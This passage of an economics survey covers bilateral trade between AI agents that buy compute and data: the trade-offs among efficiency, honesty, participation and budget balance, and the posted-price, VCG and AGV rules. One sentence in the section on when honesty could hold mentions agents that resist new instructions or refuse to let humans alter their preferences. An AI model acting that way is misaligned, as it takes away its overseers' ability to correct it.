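Neeman (2004) found another hidden requirement: a trader's beliefs about the others must reveal its own preferences. In the two-by-two example, the bet deters a $0 seller from lying because that seller expects to meet a $20 buyer. But an agent might have a cost of $0 because its principal has just cancelled a job, and still know that processors are scarce everywhere. It would judge the odds as an $80 seller does, so the bet would not deter it.

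Public information probably removes much of the correlation as well. If both agents can see the going rental price, they already know how scarce processors are, and only the remaining correlation is useful for a bet. When little remains, the bets must be very large. Simpler rules avoid such bets but achieve less. In *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2024) proved that a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer achieves at least 63% of the best possible welfare (the good's value to whoever ends up with it), however the values are correlated. They also showed that no rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides can guarantee any fixed fraction of that welfare.

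### Data whose quality only one side knows

Even when values are correlated, each trader may know exactly what the good is worth to it. A buyer of data often doesn't, because the data's worth to it depends on things the seller knows, such as how many of the labels are wrong. Economists call such values interdependent.

Suppose better data gives its owner a larger competitive advantage, so selling it costs the owner more. This cost, c, is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. The data is always worth 1.5c to the buyer, so every sale would be worthwhile, but the buyer does not know c. If the buyer offers $60, only sellers with costs below $60 accept. Their costs average $30, so their data is worth an average of $45 to the buyer, which loses $15 on average. At any price, the data the buyer gets is worth, on average, at most three-quarters of what it pays. This is adverse selection,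 in which an offer attracts mainly the goods that are not worth the price.

No other voluntary, unsubsidised rule can produce trade in this market. Getting sellers to report their costs truthfully raises each one's virtual cost to 2c, which exceeds the buyer's value of 1.5c. No sales therefore take place, although both sides know that every sale would produce a gain. The buyer could avoid the problem by inspecting the data first, but it may then no longer need to pay for it.

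In the market for data to train language models, the buyer may know more than the seller. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models a developer that can measure a dataset's quality by training on small samples, while the owner has only a rough signal of it. Everyone knows what it costs the owner to prepare and transfer the data, and even poor data is worth more than that. If the developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it pays just this cost for good and poor data alike. Every worthwhile sale happens, but the developer keeps all the gains. He, Yang and Zhao warn that this could reduce the supply of data in the long run.

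They also consider owners that set their own reserve prices. Suppose good data is worth $100 to the developer and poor data $20, the two are equally common, and the owner's signal is right 80% of the time. An owner that prices its data at expected value will ask $84 after a good signal and $36 after a bad one. The developer buys good datasets at either price and profits most from those whose owners received the wrong signal. It refuses all the poor ones, even if they would cost only $5 to supply. More accurate signals would raise owners' share of the gains from good data, but the poor datasets would still go unsold unless owners became nearly certain of their quality or asked for less than the data's expected value.

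Compute has hidden qualities too, such as unreliable network links, but a buyer can measure many of these with a short test that does not use up the rest of the block. Private values are therefore a more reasonable assumption for compute than for data.

### Shared ownership

With private values, one-sided ownership is the main obstacle to efficient trade. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) studied partners who each own a share of a good and whose values for it are independent draws from the same distribution. They proved that an efficient, truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised trading rule always exists if the shares are equal, and never exists if one partner owns everything.

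Suppose two agents own shares r and 1 − r of the block of compute, and the block's value to each is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. After paying the agents enough to take part and be honest, an efficient rule leaves an average of

$33.33 − $50 × [r² + (1 − r)²]

per encounter. With one owner, this is the familiar deficit of $16.67. With equal shares, it is a surplus of $8.33. It reaches zero when the larger share is about 79%.

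Shared ownership helps because a half-owner does not know whether it will end up buying or selling. If it exaggerates the block's value, it risks buying the other half for too much, and if it understates the value, it risks selling its own half for too little. A sole owner can only sell, so it does not risk overpaying when it exaggerates.

Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that works whenever efficient trade is possible. Two equal partners each submit a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes the block and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, an agent with value v bids v²/200 dollars. If the values are $80 and $40, the bids are $32 and $8. The first agent pays $24 for a half that is worth $40 to it and $20 to its partner, so it gains $16 and its partner gains $4.

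Several firms that buy a cluster together could hold equal shares in each night's use and let their agents bid this way. A firm that rents out its own idle machines is a sole owner, and perfect efficiency remains impossible even with more buyers. Such a firm could sell half of a future night before either side knows what the block will be worth to it. The two agents would then start the night as equal partners.

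Shared ownership is less reliable for data whose quality only one partner knows. In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu surveys the research and finds that differences in what the partners know become a major obstacle when their values are interdependent.

### Compute and data held by different agents

An agent training a model needs both compute and data, and different firms may own them. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two agents and two different assets. Each agent privately knows what each asset is worth to it alone and what the pair is worth. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separate values added together, and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade is possible depends on who owns what at the start:

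| Two different assets | One agent owns both | Each agent owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions, if owning both can be a burden | Impossible |

Suppose one agent owns a block of compute and the other owns a dataset. Either asset alone is worth at most $100 to either agent, but either agent could use both to train a model. The pair is worth $280 to the compute owner and $250 to the data owner, so the compute owner should get both. Under the cheapest version of VCG, the compute owner pays $150 and the data owner receives $100, which leaves the broker with $50. Neither agent loses by trading, because the compute owner gains $130 and the data owner gets $100, and neither asset could have been worth more than $100 alone. The broker has money left whenever both agents value the pair at more than $200.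 If they nearly always do, efficient trade needs no subsidy on average. If the pair is usually worth only slightly more than its parts, this surplus disappears.

That result assumes that only one agent can end up with each asset. It therefore fits an exclusive licence to a dataset better than an ordinary copy. If copying is free and harmless, efficiency requires both agents to have the data, and only the compute remains to be allocated.

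Two datasets about the same customers are likely to be substitutes. If each agent owns one, no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile exchange between them without a subsidy. Yenmez (2012), in *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently*, found the same impossibility for agents that each want only one of several different goods and start with one each. Efficient trade was possible when the agents instead started with equal shares in all of the goods.

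When one agent owns both substitutes, efficient trade is possible only if the pair can be worth less than one asset alone. This can happen with datasets if each one brings storage costs and legal duties. It does not happen with processors that the owner can switch off, so efficient trade is impossible when one agent owns both of them.

When two agents each start with one of two identical blocks of compute, Figueroa and Skreta show that efficient trade is always possible if both agents' values come from the same distribution and a second block is worth at least as much to each agent as the first. An example is two firms that each own one machine and have jobs that run much better on two. If one firm owns both machines and gains from trade are uncertain, efficient trade is again impossible.

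## Checking whether the theorem applies to AI agents

The theorem also assumes that each trader pursues its own gain, values every unit of money equally, knows its own value for the good, and chooses its best response to the other traders' strategies. Developers could build AI agents that depart from all of these assumptions, and the simplest proposal is to train them to be honest. If no agent misstated its value, every worthwhile trade would happen under the midpoint rule, both sides would gain from each trade, and the broker would need no subsidy.

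Some models already report honestly when they can't gain by lying. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which honest bidding was a dominant strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while another did so in only one.

### The game between principals

An honest agent can report only what it knows, and it usually learns its principal's value from the principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on behalf of individuals and gives each one a reservation value, a limit beyond which it must never agree to a deal. If a buying agent's principal values the block of compute at $80 but sets this limit at $61.67, the agent can truthfully tell the seller that it may not pay more than $61.67, even though a shading trader would have made the same offer.

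Suppose the market uses the midpoint rule and each principal chooses between two instructions. The honest instruction sets the limit at the true value or cost. The shading instruction follows the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found. A buyer with a value above $25 sets its limit at two-thirds of the value plus $8.33, and a seller with a cost below $75 sets its limit at two-thirds of the cost plus $25. All other traders use their true figures. The average gains per encounter are:

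| | Seller's principal is honest | Seller's principal shades |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's principal is honest | Buyer $8.33, seller $8.33 | Buyer $5.21, seller $10.68 |
| Buyer's principal shades | Buyer $10.68, seller $5.21 | Buyer $7.03, seller $7.03 |

Each principal earns more by shading, whatever the other does, so both shade, and each ends up $1.30 worse off than if both had been honest. For example, if the block is worth $60 to the buyer and costs the seller $45, the buyer sets a limit of $48.33 and the seller sets one of $55, so their agents fail to agree even though both agents are honest. Giving the principals more instructions to choose from would not change this outcome, because each principal's shading is the best reply to the other's.

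A different trading rule cannot solve the problem either. If an agent honestly passes on whatever number its principal enters, it is in effect part of the rule, and the theorem applies directly to the principals, who are the traders. Training agents to be honest therefore moves the incentive to misreport from the agents to their principals.

Online advertisers already give a budget or a target cost to software that bids for them in thousands of auctions. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) examines whether advertisers can gain by misreporting these constraints to their own software, and suggests they have less reason to do so when competition is intense for every search query.

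Users can gain by misreporting to their own agents, even under rules that make honesty a dominant strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied agents that play the same game many times and learn from the results. In one example, two firms' agents choose how much to produce, and each firm tells its own agent its production cost. If one firm understates its cost, its agent produces too much, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises by 12.5%. When both firms do this, each firm's profit falls by 28%. Kolumbus and Nisan also found gains from misreporting in repeated second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and an honest bid is the best choice in any single round. A designer who chooses a truthful rule for learning agents therefore still has to check whether users do best by reporting honestly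 to those agents.

A platform might try to ban harmful instructions. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of agents as a game between their owners. In their example, two firms negotiate a contract. Each picks a strong or a cheap model, and one of them can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Both firms pick the cheap model, one adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool raises their combined earnings from 7.80 to 8.47, although the firm that loses the tool earns slightly less. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that such bans need a platform that controls the tools agents use, and that owners may try to get around the bans. A ban on shading would be even harder to enforce, because the platform can see whether an agent calls a tool but can't tell a shaded limit of $61.67 from an honest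 one.

### When honesty could hold

The theorem would not apply to honest agents if their principals could not misreport values through them, because its honesty condition matters only for traders that are able to misreport. For example, one provider might supply both agents, fix how they report, and have them work out each principal's value from records that the principal cannot edit, such as a job queue. The midpoint rule would then be efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised.

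Principals would have a reason to accept such an arrangement, since each gains $8.33 on average when both sides are honest, compared with $7.03 when both shade. But they would need to commit before learning what the block is worth to them. A buyer that already knows its value is $100 expects to gain $25 in the honest market and $28.13 in the shading market, where it misses some trades but pays less in the others. Every buyer with a value above about $85 prefers the shading market, as does every seller with a cost below about $15.

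The arrangement also fails if a principal can quietly switch to another provider, because shading against an honest partner pays $10.68. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes training, which shapes one model's disposition, from rules enforced while agents operate, which bind every agent regardless of who built it. Honesty training by one developer does not stop another from selling agents that shade, so the market would need a way to prove which instructions an agent runs. A principal could also enter a false value even if its agent resisted new instructions or, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers, refused to let humans alter its preferences.

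Common ownership is a more reliable exception to the theorem. If one company owns both agents and uses them to move processor time between departments, payments between the two do not affect its total profit. Shading would gain the company nothing and lose it $2.60 per encounter in missed trades, so it should tell both agents to report honestly. But if department heads write the instructions and earn bonuses on their own department's profit, the original game applies again.

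### Markets with some honest traders

Perhaps only some principals have their agents misreport values to get a better price. Saran (2011), in *Bilateral trading with naive traders*, studied markets in which a known share of traders always report the truth. A designer can then use the honest traders' gains to pay the strategic ones, and *Bilateral trading with contingent contracts* notes that full efficiency becomes possible once the honest share passes a threshold below 50%. But Saran proved that getting the most out of such a market requires taking all of the honest traders' gains, and that no rule under which traders never regret a trade can achieve this. Such an arrangement is unlikely to last among AI agents, because a principal that sees its honest agent give away every gain can change the agent's instructions, which reduces the honest share on which the rule depends.

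If the rule stays the same, honest traders can even make the outcome less efficient. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) gives an example that uses the midpoint rule, with seller costs of $10 or $70 and buyer values of $30 or $90. When every trader is strategic, all worthwhile trades happen in an equilibrium where the $10 seller and the $30 buyer both name $30, and the $70 seller and the $90 buyer both name $70. The $30 buyer gains nothing from trading with a strategic $10 seller, but it has no better option.

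Now suppose that a few sellers honestly ask for $10. The $30 buyer can bid $10 instead of $30 and pay those sellers $10 instead of $20, losing only trades with strategic sellers that earned it no profit. The efficient equilibrium therefore disappears as soon as any traders are honest. When Possajennikov and Saran tested this by sometimes pairing people with honest computers, efficiency did not fall. People shaded about as much as before, and efficiency rose in some cases only because the computers never missed a worthwhile trade.

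Honest traders can also help if the two sides talk before they bid. Saran (2012) found in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* that strategic traders then misrepresent their values less. Possajennikov and Saran explain that a strategic trader who exaggerates during the talk could lose a favourable deal with an honest one.

### Spending limits

An agent's wallet usually has a spending cap. Below the cap, each dollar paid still reduces the agent's payoff by a dollar, but the agent cannot pay more than the cap, however valuable the block is. If the buyer's agent can pay at most $50, it cannot buy from a seller with a cost above $50 unless the seller accepts a loss. Even if the two sides know each other's values, the cap blocks a worthwhile trade in one encounter in eight, and the lost gains from trade average $2.08 per encounter.

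Pommey's *Asymmetric Information, Liquidity Constraints, and Efficient Trade* proves the exact condition for efficient trade under such caps. Each agent can contribute at most what it would give up, on average, to take part, or what it is able to pay, whichever is smaller. Together, these contributions must cover the deficit of a rule that gives every agent the full value created. In the compute example this deficit is $66.67, the average value of the block to whichever agent values it more. With a sole owner and no cap, the buyer can contribute $50 and the seller nothing, which leaves the familiar shortfall of $16.67. A cap can increase this shortfall but not reduce it.

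Caps can also undo the advantage of shared ownership. Two equal partners can contribute $37.50 each, which covers the deficit with $8.33 to spare. If each wallet holds only $30, they can contribute only $60 in total, which doesn't cover the deficit, so efficient trade becomes impossible. Pommey finds that when partners have different amounts of money, the one with less should start with a larger share.

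Some bidding agents care about money only when they reach a limit. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) models a range of agents, from those that count every dollar they spend to those that ignore cost as long as they earn a required return. An agent told to get the block for $80 or less, and to ignore the price otherwise, has no reason to shade its bid. But its principal still wants to pay less and can write $61.67 into the instruction instead of $80, so this is again a game between the principals.

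### Risk aversion

Strong risk aversion weakens the trade-off because a risk-averse trader makes offers closer to its true value or cost to reduce the chance of missing a deal. Suppose a buyer with a value of $80 makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the seller accepts anything above its cost. A risk-neutral buyer offers $40. A buyer whose utility is the square root of its gain offers $53.33, and the offer approaches $80 as risk aversion increases further. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2008) proves that a class of simple rules generally approaches full efficiency as risk aversion grows without limit, even when the rules must ensure that no trader regrets taking part.

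In one case where Garratt and Pycia found fully efficient trade, owning the good makes each of the owner's dollars more useful. Suppose the buyer and the seller each have $100, and a coin toss decides which of them gets both the good and all $200. The seller expects to do exactly as well as by keeping the good, and the buyer expects to do better than without the good. Neither has to report how much they value the good, so neither can lie about it. No other arrangement would help one without hurting the other. Their general result also uses lotteries, with stakes limited to what the traders own.

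A principal could write instructions that make its agent act as if it were risk averse, but this would not bring the same benefit. Suppose the instructions penalize losing the deal so heavily that the agent offers $72.73 instead of $40. Its average gain falls from $16 to $5.29, so a risk-neutral principal would rewrite the instructions. Garratt and Pycia's result therefore helps only when the principals really are risk averse, or when their wealth strongly affects what they would pay. That is plausible for a start-up buying a month of scarce compute, but much less so for a large firm whose agent buys data for a few cents at a time.

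### Uncertain values and mismatched mandates

An agent may not know what the block is worth to its principal. Shahidi and colleagues note that principals cannot fully describe what they want and that agents can misread what they are told. If the agents are risk neutral and act on their best estimates, the theorem should apply to those estimates as it does to known values, provided that the estimates are private, independent and spread over overlapping ranges. Errors in the estimates then add a further loss. If a buyer's agent estimates a $60 value at $45, it will turn down a seller with a cost of $50, whatever the trading rule.

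In the extreme case, neither agent knows anything beyond the $50 average. They have no private information, so the impossibility result no longer applies, but they also lose the gains from trade because they cannot tell which trades are worthwhile.

When a good's value is the same for any buyer but uncertain, two agents can also fail to trade because they estimate it differently. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, considers agents with fixed mandates, or instructions about how to divide the value. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of the value as the seller's agent estimates it, m_S. The buyer's agent must secure a share σ of the value as it estimates it, m_B. They can trade only if

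(1 − η) m_S ≤ (1 − σ) m_B.

Suppose both mandates give the buyer 20% of the estimated value. If the seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and the buyer's agent at $90, the seller's agent asks for $80 and the buyer's agent can pay at most $72. They do not trade, even if the seller's cost is only $40. Neither agent has broken its mandate or lied, so proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help. Evidence about why its estimate is higher might help if it changed the buyer's agent's estimate.

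These failures are in addition to those in the theorem. But disagreement does not always reduce trade. If the seller's agent has the lower estimate, trade can go through even when the buyer's mandate demands a larger share than the seller's mandate offers. Xie's model predicts that principals will write stricter mandates when they cannot check how the other agent works.

### Agents that do not find their best replies

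The theorem describes what traders do in equilibrium, which agents with limited computation may not reach. Some mistakes make trade more efficient. *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade* finds that overestimating how similar others' tastes are to their own makes traders shade their offers less under rules like the midpoint rule, which reduces the inefficiency but does not remove it.

Other mistakes lose more trades. Suppose each agent thinks only one step ahead, assuming that the other's offers are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and choosing its best reply. A buyer then bids two-thirds of its value, and a seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $33.33. Both shade more than in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, so they trade only when the gain is at least $50. The average gain is $8.33 per encounter, compared with $14.06 in that equilibrium.

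*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason a fixed number of steps in this way. The revelation principle fails for them, so a designer cannot assume that a truthful rule does as well as any other. If the designer still requires a truthful rule and can observe how many steps each trader takes, Myerson and Satterthwaite's account of the best rules applies with one change. Otherwise, the only truthful rules left are posted prices, possibly chosen at random.

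Whether honesty is optimal in the Bayesian sense also depends on an agent's beliefs about the other side's costs or values. If a new model changes those beliefs for agents on one side of the market, they may start to gain by lying even if they compute perfectly.

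## Choosing which property to give up

Where the theorem applies, a designer must give up at least one of the four properties. Most working markets give up efficiency. They need no subsidy, but some worthwhile trades fail. A subsidy can restore those trades, as can a contract that binds both sides before they know their values. The running example compares the cost of each choice with the first-best gains of $16.67 per encounter.

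### Rules that lose some trades

A posted price p attracts buyers with values from p to $100 and sellers with costs from zero to p. These buyers' average value is (100 + p)/2 and these sellers' average cost is p/2, so the average gain per trade is $50 whatever the price. The price affects only how often trades happen. At $30, 70% of buyers and 30% of sellers accept, so 21% of encounters end in a trade and the average gain per encounter is $10.50. The best price is $50, at which 25% of encounters end in a trade and the average gain per encounter is $12.50, or 75% of the first-best.

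A seller with cost c that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer asks for (100 + c)/2, and the buyer accepts with probability (100 − c)/200. Buyers who accept have an average value of 75 + c/4, so a sale produces an average gain of 3(100 − c)/4. Multiplying this by the chance of a sale gives an expected gain of 3(100 − c)²/800. The expected gain is $24 when the seller's cost is $20, and the average over all sellers is again $12.50. But the seller gets $8.33 of this average and the buyer $4.17, while under the posted price each gets $6.25. If the buyer makes the offer, the shares are reversed.

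The midpoint rule does better if the agents play Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, in which they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. A gap of x dollars has probability density (100 − x)/10,000, so the gains average

∫ x(100 − x)/10,000 dx, from x = 25 to x = 100,

which is $14.06, or 84% of the first-best.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no unsubsidised rule can improve on this. In this example, their budget test requires an average gap of at least $50 among the pairs that trade. Pairs with larger gaps create slack, which pairs with smaller gaps use up. Letting a pair with a $40 gap trade adds $40 to the gains and uses $20 of slack, while a pair with a $10 gap adds $10 and uses $80. The best rule therefore admits pairs from the largest gap down until the slack runs out. If it admits every gap above t, the average gap is (100 + 2t)/3, which equals $50 when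 t is $25. The second-best is therefore $14.06.

The midpoint rule does not guarantee this figure, because it has other equilibria. In one, every agent that would accept a price of $50 names exactly $50, while all other buyers bid zero and all other sellers ask for $100. No agent can gain by changing its offer, and the market yields $12.50, the same as a posted price. In another, all buyers bid zero and all sellers ask for $100, so almost nothing trades.

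A broker that runs the market for its own profit loses many more trades. After giving both sides enough to report honestly, its profit on a trade averages the virtual value minus the virtual cost, or 2(v − c) − 100. It therefore allows a trade only when value exceeds cost by at least $50. It can do this by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost plus $50 and paying the seller the buyer's reported value minus $50. With a value of $90 and a cost of $20, the buyer pays $70, the seller receives $40 and the broker keeps $30. Only one encounter in eight ends in a trade. The gains average $8.33 per encounter, and the broker keeps half of them.

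### Paying for the missing trades

The VCG mechanism recovers all $16.67 of the gains from trade, but needs a subsidy of the same size. Compared with the second-best mechanism, the sponsor pays $16.67 to add $2.60 to the gains. The subsidy goes to the traders, so a sponsor that values their payoffs as much as its own money loses nothing, but a commercial platform would count the subsidy as a loss.

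A smaller subsidy buys more per dollar. The sponsor can use it to lower the $25 threshold:

| Smallest gap that trades | Subsidy per encounter | Gains per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 | $14.06 |
| $20 | $2.13 | $14.93 |
| $10 | $8.10 | $16.20 |
| $0 | $16.67 | $16.67 |

The first dollar of subsidy adds about 50 cents to the gains from trade, but the last adds almost nothing, because in the trades that remain the buyer values the good only slightly more than the seller does.

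Subsidies also attract fraud. Under VCG, two wallets with the same owner could report a value of $100 and a cost of zero. The buyer would pay nothing, the seller would receive $100, and the owner could repeat this indefinitely without delivering any compute. VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy only for agents acting separately, so two agents can profit by lying together. This is a serious problem because Ling and colleagues found that many payments in this market already pass between wallets with a common funder. A sponsor would have to verify that the two sides are independent before paying anything.

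### Signing before the values are known

The traders could fund the VCG subsidy if they paid before learning their values. Each side expects to receive $16.67 per encounter under VCG, so each would be willing to pay a fee of $8.33 in advance. The two fees cover the average deficit and leave each side with $8.33, which is more than the $7.03 it would get under the second-best rule. Once an agent has paid the fee, it has no reason to leave, since VCG never makes a trader worse off than not trading. The broker still carries the risk, because it keeps $16.67 when there is no trade and loses up to $83.33 when there is one. Sham pairs also remain profitable.

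The expected-externality rule, also called the AGV rule after d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, removes the broker's risk. Under VCG, a buyer that takes the block pays the cost its seller reported, whereas under AGV a buyer pays the cost its report would impose on sellers, averaged over all possible sellers. A buyer that reports v takes the block from sellers with costs below v. It meets such a seller with probability v/100, and their costs average v/2, so it pays v²/200 dollars. Likewise, a seller that reports c receives the value its report would give buyers, averaged over all possible buyers, which is 50 − c²/200 dollars.

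Because each of these amounts depends on only one side's report, the other side can pay or receive it without any change in its own incentives. The broker can therefore pass all the money directly from the buyer to the seller. With a fixed refund of $25 to the buyer, which divides the gains equally, the buyer pays the seller

25 + (v² − c²)/200 dollars,

whether or not the block changes hands. A buyer with value v that reports r expects to get vr/100 in value and to pay r²/200 plus a constant. This is best for the buyer when r = v, so honesty is optimal if the seller is honest too. Trade is efficient, and the budget balances exactly in every encounter. Sham pairs gain nothing, because their owner would only be paying itself.

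The rule gives up interim participation. A buyer with value v expects a payoff of v²/200 − 8.33, which is negative for any value below about $41. A buyer with no use for the block expects to lose $8.33. Sellers with costs above about $59 also expect a loss. Together, the most reluctant buyer and the most reluctant seller expect to lose $16.67, the same shortfall as the VCG deficit.

A framework contract can make this acceptable. Suppose two firms consider signing a contract in January that covers a block of compute every night for a year, and each night's value and cost become known only that afternoon. In January each firm expects to gain $8.33 a night, so both should sign. But a firm that already knows it will seldom need extra compute is in the position of a low-value buyer and will refuse. The firms therefore have to sign before either has private information that would make it expect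 to lose.

The contract also has to be binding. When a seller with a cost of $90 meets a buyer with a value of $95, the seller hands over the block for $29.63 and loses about $60. The seller would then prefer to default, so the contract needs either deposits large enough to cover such losses or a broker that already controls access to the machines. An agent with little money and no legal identity could not credibly commit to it.

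The table shows the results for a single encounter. The payoffs are averages over all values and costs, and a negative payoff for the broker is a subsidy.

| Rule | Trade happens when | Gains (share of first-best) | Buyer / seller / broker | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of $50 | v ≥ $50 and c ≤ $50 | $12.50 (75%) | $6.25 / $6.25 / $0 | Efficiency |
| Seller's offer | v ≥ (100 + c)/2 | $12.50 (75%) | $4.17 / $8.33 / $0 | Efficiency |
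| Midpoint rule, linear equilibrium | v − c ≥ $25 | $14.06 (84%) | $7.03 / $7.03 / $0 | Efficiency |
| Profit-maximising broker | v − c ≥ $50 | $8.33 (50%) | $2.08 / $2.08 / $4.17 | Efficiency |
| VCG | v > c | $16.67 (100%) | $16.67 / $16.67 / −$16.67 | Budget balance |
| AGV | v > c | $16.67 (100%) | $8.33 / $8.33 / $0 | Interim participation |

### Why giving up truthfulness gains nothing

The table has no row for giving up truthfulness because doing so does not let a market keep efficiency, budget balance and participation, at least when traders play their best replies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* lists this as an option and gives posted-price bargaining as the example, but a posted price is truthful and inefficient.

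By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of a rule under which agents misreport can be reproduced by a truthful rule with the same trades and payments. For example, agents shade their offers under the midpoint rule, but a broker could instead collect true values and costs, allow trade when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, and set the price at (v + c)/3 + $16.67. With a value of $80 and a cost of $40, the shaded offers are $61.67 and $51.67, and their midpoint is $56.67. The broker's formula gives the same price. Truthful reporting is a best reply under the broker's rule because shading was a best reply under the midpoint rule. If a rule under which agents misreport could be efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised in equilibrium, the equivalent truthful rule would be too, and the theorem rules that out.

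A designer can also give up the assumption that agents find their best replies, but whether they do depends on the agents and their principals, not on the rule.

### How large the loss can be

The second-best rule loses 16% of the gains in the running example. With other distributions it can lose up to half, a limit that Liu and colleagues established. Before their result, researchers knew only that the share of the gains it was guaranteed to keep was between 32% and 74%.

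A small example shows where larger losses come from. Suppose a buyer's value is $100 with probability 1% and $0.25 otherwise, while a seller's cost is zero with probability 1% and $99.75 otherwise. In 10,000 encounters, a $100 buyer meets a zero-cost seller once, for a gain of $100. A $0.25 buyer meets a zero-cost seller 99 times, and a $100 buyer meets a $99.75 seller another 99 times, for a gain of $0.25 each time. The first-best total gain is $149.50.

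The small trades are hard to preserve because they give eager traders a reason to pose as reluctant ones. If the market completes a share s of the small trades, a buyer that values a block at $100 but claims a value of $0.25 gets it from a zero-cost seller with probability s and pays $99.75 less than it is worth to the buyer. Keeping all the eager buyers and sellers honest over the 10,000 encounters costs $199.50 × s, while the trades produce gains of $100 + $49.50 × s. The gains cover the cost only if s is at most two-thirds, so the best rule cancels a third of the small trades and achieves $133, or 89% of the first-best.

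When each side has two possible values, the loss can hardly be worse than this. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, proved that the second-best is then always at least 8/9 of the first-best. If one side has two possible values and the other any finite number, it is at least 4/5. They also found a minimum of 72.5% for continuous cases in which the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate. This means that as a seller raises its price, each further dollar drives away a growing share of the remaining buyers. A uniform distribution between $0 and $100 meets this condition, as do many other standard distributions, so a loss near one-half requires unusual ones.

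Liu and colleagues' worst case is a more elaborate version of the small example. A few sellers have zero cost, a few buyers have the highest possible value, and the rest fall in between. Only pairs of these two extremes create a budget surplus. Under the best rule, that surplus goes to pairs with at least one extreme trader, and every trade between two ordinary traders fails. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one-half to markets with many buyers and sellers.

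These guarantees apply to the best rule for each pair of distributions, and that rule may be complicated. Simpler rules guarantee less. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites a result that a profit-maximising broker's rule can yield an arbitrarily small share of the first-best.

### Letting one side name the price

Letting only the seller make offers can also lose most of the gains from trade. Suppose a seller has data that costs nothing to copy, and the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for any p from $1 to $100. Every price in this range earns the seller $1 on average, so a slight increase in the chance that the buyer's value is $100 would make $100 the most profitable price. At that price, the seller sells in only 1% of encounters and the gains average $1, although the data is worth $5.61 to the average buyer. If the buyer made the offer instead,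 it would offer almost nothing, the seller would accept, and the gains would average the full $5.61.

The random-offerer rule tosses a coin to decide which side names the price. It yields $3.30 here, or 59% of the first-best, and $12.50 in the compute example, where the two sides get equal shares. Bei and colleagues proved that the rule always achieves at least 1/e of the first-best, or about 37%. They showed that the seller's expected profit when it makes the offer, plus the buyer's expected profit when the buyer does, is at least 2/e, or about 74%, of the first-best gains. A trade's gains are at least as large as the offering side's profit, so the coin toss achieves at least half of that.

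The exact share of the first-best gains from trade that the random-offerer rule guarantees for one buyer and one seller is still unknown, but it lies between 1/e (about 36.8%) and 43.7%. Shang and Chen (2026) established the upper bound in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* by constructing distributions for which the rule achieves only 43.7%. They started with a seller distribution that has a cluster of sellers at the lowest cost, replaced the cluster with a shrunken copy of the whole distribution, and repeated the step so that losses accumulated at every scale. The rule always achieves at least half of the second-best gains.

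A designer may also care how the two sides divide the gains. Requiring equal average payoffs can greatly reduce the total. In the data example, no truthful rule can give the seller more than $1 on average, so equal payoffs would limit the total to $2 out of $5.61, and that share falls further as the highest possible value rises. In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) propose instead that each side get the same fraction of the most it could get under any truthful rule. They proved that a random-offerer rule with a suitably weighted coin always meets this standard and still achieves at least half of the second-best.

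### Why robust rules reduce to posted prices

Under the midpoint and random-offerer rules, honesty is optimal for at least one side only in the Bayesian sense. A designer may want honesty to be a dominant strategy for both sides, and may also want neither side to regret taking part and the seller to receive exactly what the buyer pays in every encounter. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, under technical conditions, only posted prices, possibly chosen at random, meet these requirements.

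If a rule uses no randomness, makes honesty a dominant strategy and balances the budget exactly, it must set the same price for every trade. Because honesty is a dominant strategy, the price a buyer pays cannot depend on its own report, and neither can the price a seller receives. Suppose a seller with a cost of $20 trades with a buyer who values the good at $40, and a $60 seller trades with an $80 buyer. The $20 seller must then also trade with the $80 buyer, since both are more eager than the partners they replace. In that trade, the $80 buyer pays what the $40 buyer pays, because both face the $20 seller's report. The $20 seller receives what the $60 seller receives, because both face the $80 buyer's report. The budget balances exactly, so these two prices must be equal, and the same argument applies to any two trades. In this example no single price works, because the $40 buyer would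 not pay the $60 that the other seller needs, so the rule cannot make both of the original trades.

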